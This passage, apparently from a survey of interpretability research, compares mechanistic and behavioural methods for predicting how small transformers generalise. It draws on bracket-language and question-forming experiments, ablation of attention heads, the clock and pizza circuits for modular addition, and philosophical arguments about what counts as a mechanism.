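A circuit traced in one network is more useful if the same pattern predicts behaviour across a family of networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether patterns do this across 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. (This is a different Li from the one who fitted Gaussian processes to networks.) They used 15 networks for each of 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay.

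The training strings fit two rules. A counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule at its third bracket. The out-of-distribution test contained only strings of this kind, so a network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

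Only networks with at least two layers learned the nesting rule. The researchers looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others, on strings from the training distribution. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most test strings had such a head.

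The more demanding test was to predict the rule for networks that had played no part in fitting the predictor. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen other network, so chance is 0.5:

| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
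| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a network's settings was more useful than looking inside it when other networks with the same settings were available, which is the situation a population model is designed for. When the settings were new, knowing them was almost useless, while the attention patterns still gave some information. However, only six combinations of settings could be scored, and the first column includes one-layer networks, whose behaviour is easy to predict from their depth.

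The same team also studied 79 transformers trained to form English questions, which shared their training settings and differed essentially only in seed. In 59 of them, an attention head attended to the auxiliary verb of the main clause. The published scores imply that about 45 of these 59 followed the tree-based rule, compared with about eight of the other 20. The presence of this head therefore predicts some of the variation between seeds, which the shared training settings cannot predict.

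### What happened when the researchers removed the patterns

An attention head that predicts a rule may not help carry it out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this by *ablation*, which means disabling a component to see what changes. They forced every attention head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after ablation, as expected if the heads supported it. *Sign-matching* heads attend to such positions only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after ablation. Disabling one head at a time gave similar but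 weaker results. In the question-forming networks, removing the predictive heads changed use of the tree-based rule by less than one percentage point on average, which is compatible with no effect.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict a rule even while suppressing it. Their evidence is somewhat indirect, because the heads they used for prediction were not exactly the heads that suppressed the rule. They made their predictions from heads classified on training-like strings, but the reversal appeared when they classified heads on the out-of-distribution strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed type between the two classifications. When the researchers grouped the networks by the heads' behaviour on training-like strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

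The test also contained only strings that the nesting rule rejects, so any change that made a network reject more strings would look like better use of the rule. On ordinary strings, half of which are valid, ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. This makes a general tendency to reject strings unlikely, but does not rule out one limited to unusual strings.

The effects of ablating components on ordinary and unusual strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a component can seem unimportant on familiar inputs but matter a great deal on new ones. Mechanistic inspection therefore has the same difficulty with untested inputs as a behavioural model.

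### One algorithm behind different circuits

Whether circuits differ between seeds also depends on how much detail the description includes. The best-studied case is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $n$. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a long disagreement about how networks do this. Early work found that transformers place numbers on circles and add their angles, a method later called the *clock*. Other researchers then found a *pizza* circuit, which averages the two points on the circle instead, and some networks contained both circuits.

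These findings cast doubt on the *universality hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on related tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. McCracken and colleagues argue that the different circuits carry out one abstract algorithm. For inputs $a$ and $b$, let $e$ be the difference between a possible answer and $a + b$. They model the network's score for that answer as

$$\text{score}(e) = \cos\frac{2\pi f_1 e}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f_2 e}{n} + \dots + \cos\frac{2\pi f_m e}{n}$$

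where $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the frequencies the network has learned. The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1. A wrong answer can come close at one frequency but is unlikely to do so at all of them.

When $n = 13$, for example, a frequency of 1 alone gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answers 0.89. Adding a frequency of 5 changes these scores to 2 and 0.69, so the margin rises from 0.11 to 1.31. Each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers, and the correct one belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after the exact theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

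This description predicts that about $\log n$ frequencies should be enough for a good margin, which makes it testable despite its generality. The number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and feed-forward networks did grow roughly logarithmically with $n$. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs are exceptions, since they learn all $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ frequencies, or 29 when $n = 59$. The networks are therefore similar mainly at the algorithmic level, and can differ in their frequencies and in how they combine their inputs.

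Correct answers alone cannot distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because both can be right on every possible pair of numbers, but the full output probabilities might. For a frequency of 1, the average of the two numbers' points on the circle lies at a distance of $|\cos(\pi(a-b)/n)|$ from the centre. With $n = 59$, that distance is 1 when the numbers are equal but only 0.03 when they differ by 29. The pizza algorithm should therefore give a weaker signal for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, although other frequencies can compensate.

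### The case for each method

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. This is a strong reason to look inside networks. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that transformers can reach nearly the lowest possible loss on bracket languages with many different attention patterns, some of which have no obvious meaning. Even uniform attention can be enough. One layer can calculate the balance of brackets up to each position, and the next can average over the positions to detect whether the balance was ever negative. This may explain why some of the nesting networks had none of the heads that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for.

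In the Markov-chain networks, Gibson and colleagues prevented an induction head from forming by forcing the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly. A large enough network could still generalise from transitions by using a task vector instead. A comparison with the four ideal predictors would put this network in the same group as one that uses an induction head, but the two might respond differently to further training or to new kinds of sequence.

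A good behavioural fit may also fail on untested inputs. Eighteen of the one-layer bracket networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but on out-of-distribution strings they only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. Accuracy on those strings was about 55%, which looks like guessing unless one examines the individual answers. A model fitted only to the ordinary strings would have missed this shortcut, but the researchers found it by comparing the networks' answers on new strings, not by tracing a circuit.

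Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the best evidence that mechanisms can help predict behaviour on new inputs. They predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. The most robust predictors were internal features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. This result favours causal analysis more than the bracket experiments do, perhaps because the researchers were predicting the correctness of individual answers rather than a general rule.

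The strongest argument for behavioural models is that they describe a family of networks directly. Predicting how a network trained from a new seed will behave requires data from several seeds. Collecting outputs is usually much easier than tracing a circuit in every network, and it is possible even when the weights are private. A circuit found in one network may not transfer to another, as with the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains.

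Access to a model's internal activity does not always improve predictions of its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations for them by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that read only the transcript. This is evidence only about those tools, but it shows that researchers need to compare a mechanistic method with a good behavioural one to determine what it adds.

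### Is the contrast misleading?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a strict division between mechanistic and behavioural methods is "at best, misleading". Philosophers of science describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, so researchers must study the phenomenon before looking for its mechanism. Behaviour, especially in unusual cases and where performance breaks down, also limits which mechanisms are plausible. Ablation depends on behaviour too, since researchers judge a component's role by how disabling it changes the output.

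In the Markov-chain study, Gibson and colleagues used output comparisons to identify four strategies and to decide which networks to trace and at what point in training.

Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the only real one, and the best level depends on what they want to explain or change. By this argument, the clock and pizza algorithms can count as different mechanisms for someone who wants to edit a circuit, but as the same mechanism for someone who wants to know why networks succeed at addition.

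Despite this argument, the methods still differ in some ways. Williams and colleagues themselves note that philosophers distinguish mechanistic models from descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture causal structure. A Gaussian process fitted as a surrogate for a network family is descriptive. It can predict the family's outputs accurately, but its lengthscale does not correspond to any network component that a researcher could remove.

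A hierarchical model can include measurements of mechanisms, though. For the question-forming transformers, let $h_j$ be 1 if network $j$ has the predictive attention head and 0 if it does not. The log-odds that the network follows the tree-based rule on sentence $i$ could then be

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h_j + u_j + v_i$$

where $u_j$ and $v_i$ are random effects for networks and sentences. If adding $h_j$ substantially reduces the variance of $u_j$, the head accounts for much of the difference between seeds. The coefficient $\beta_1$ would still measure only an association, and the ablation results suggest that in these networks the heads themselves do not cause the difference.
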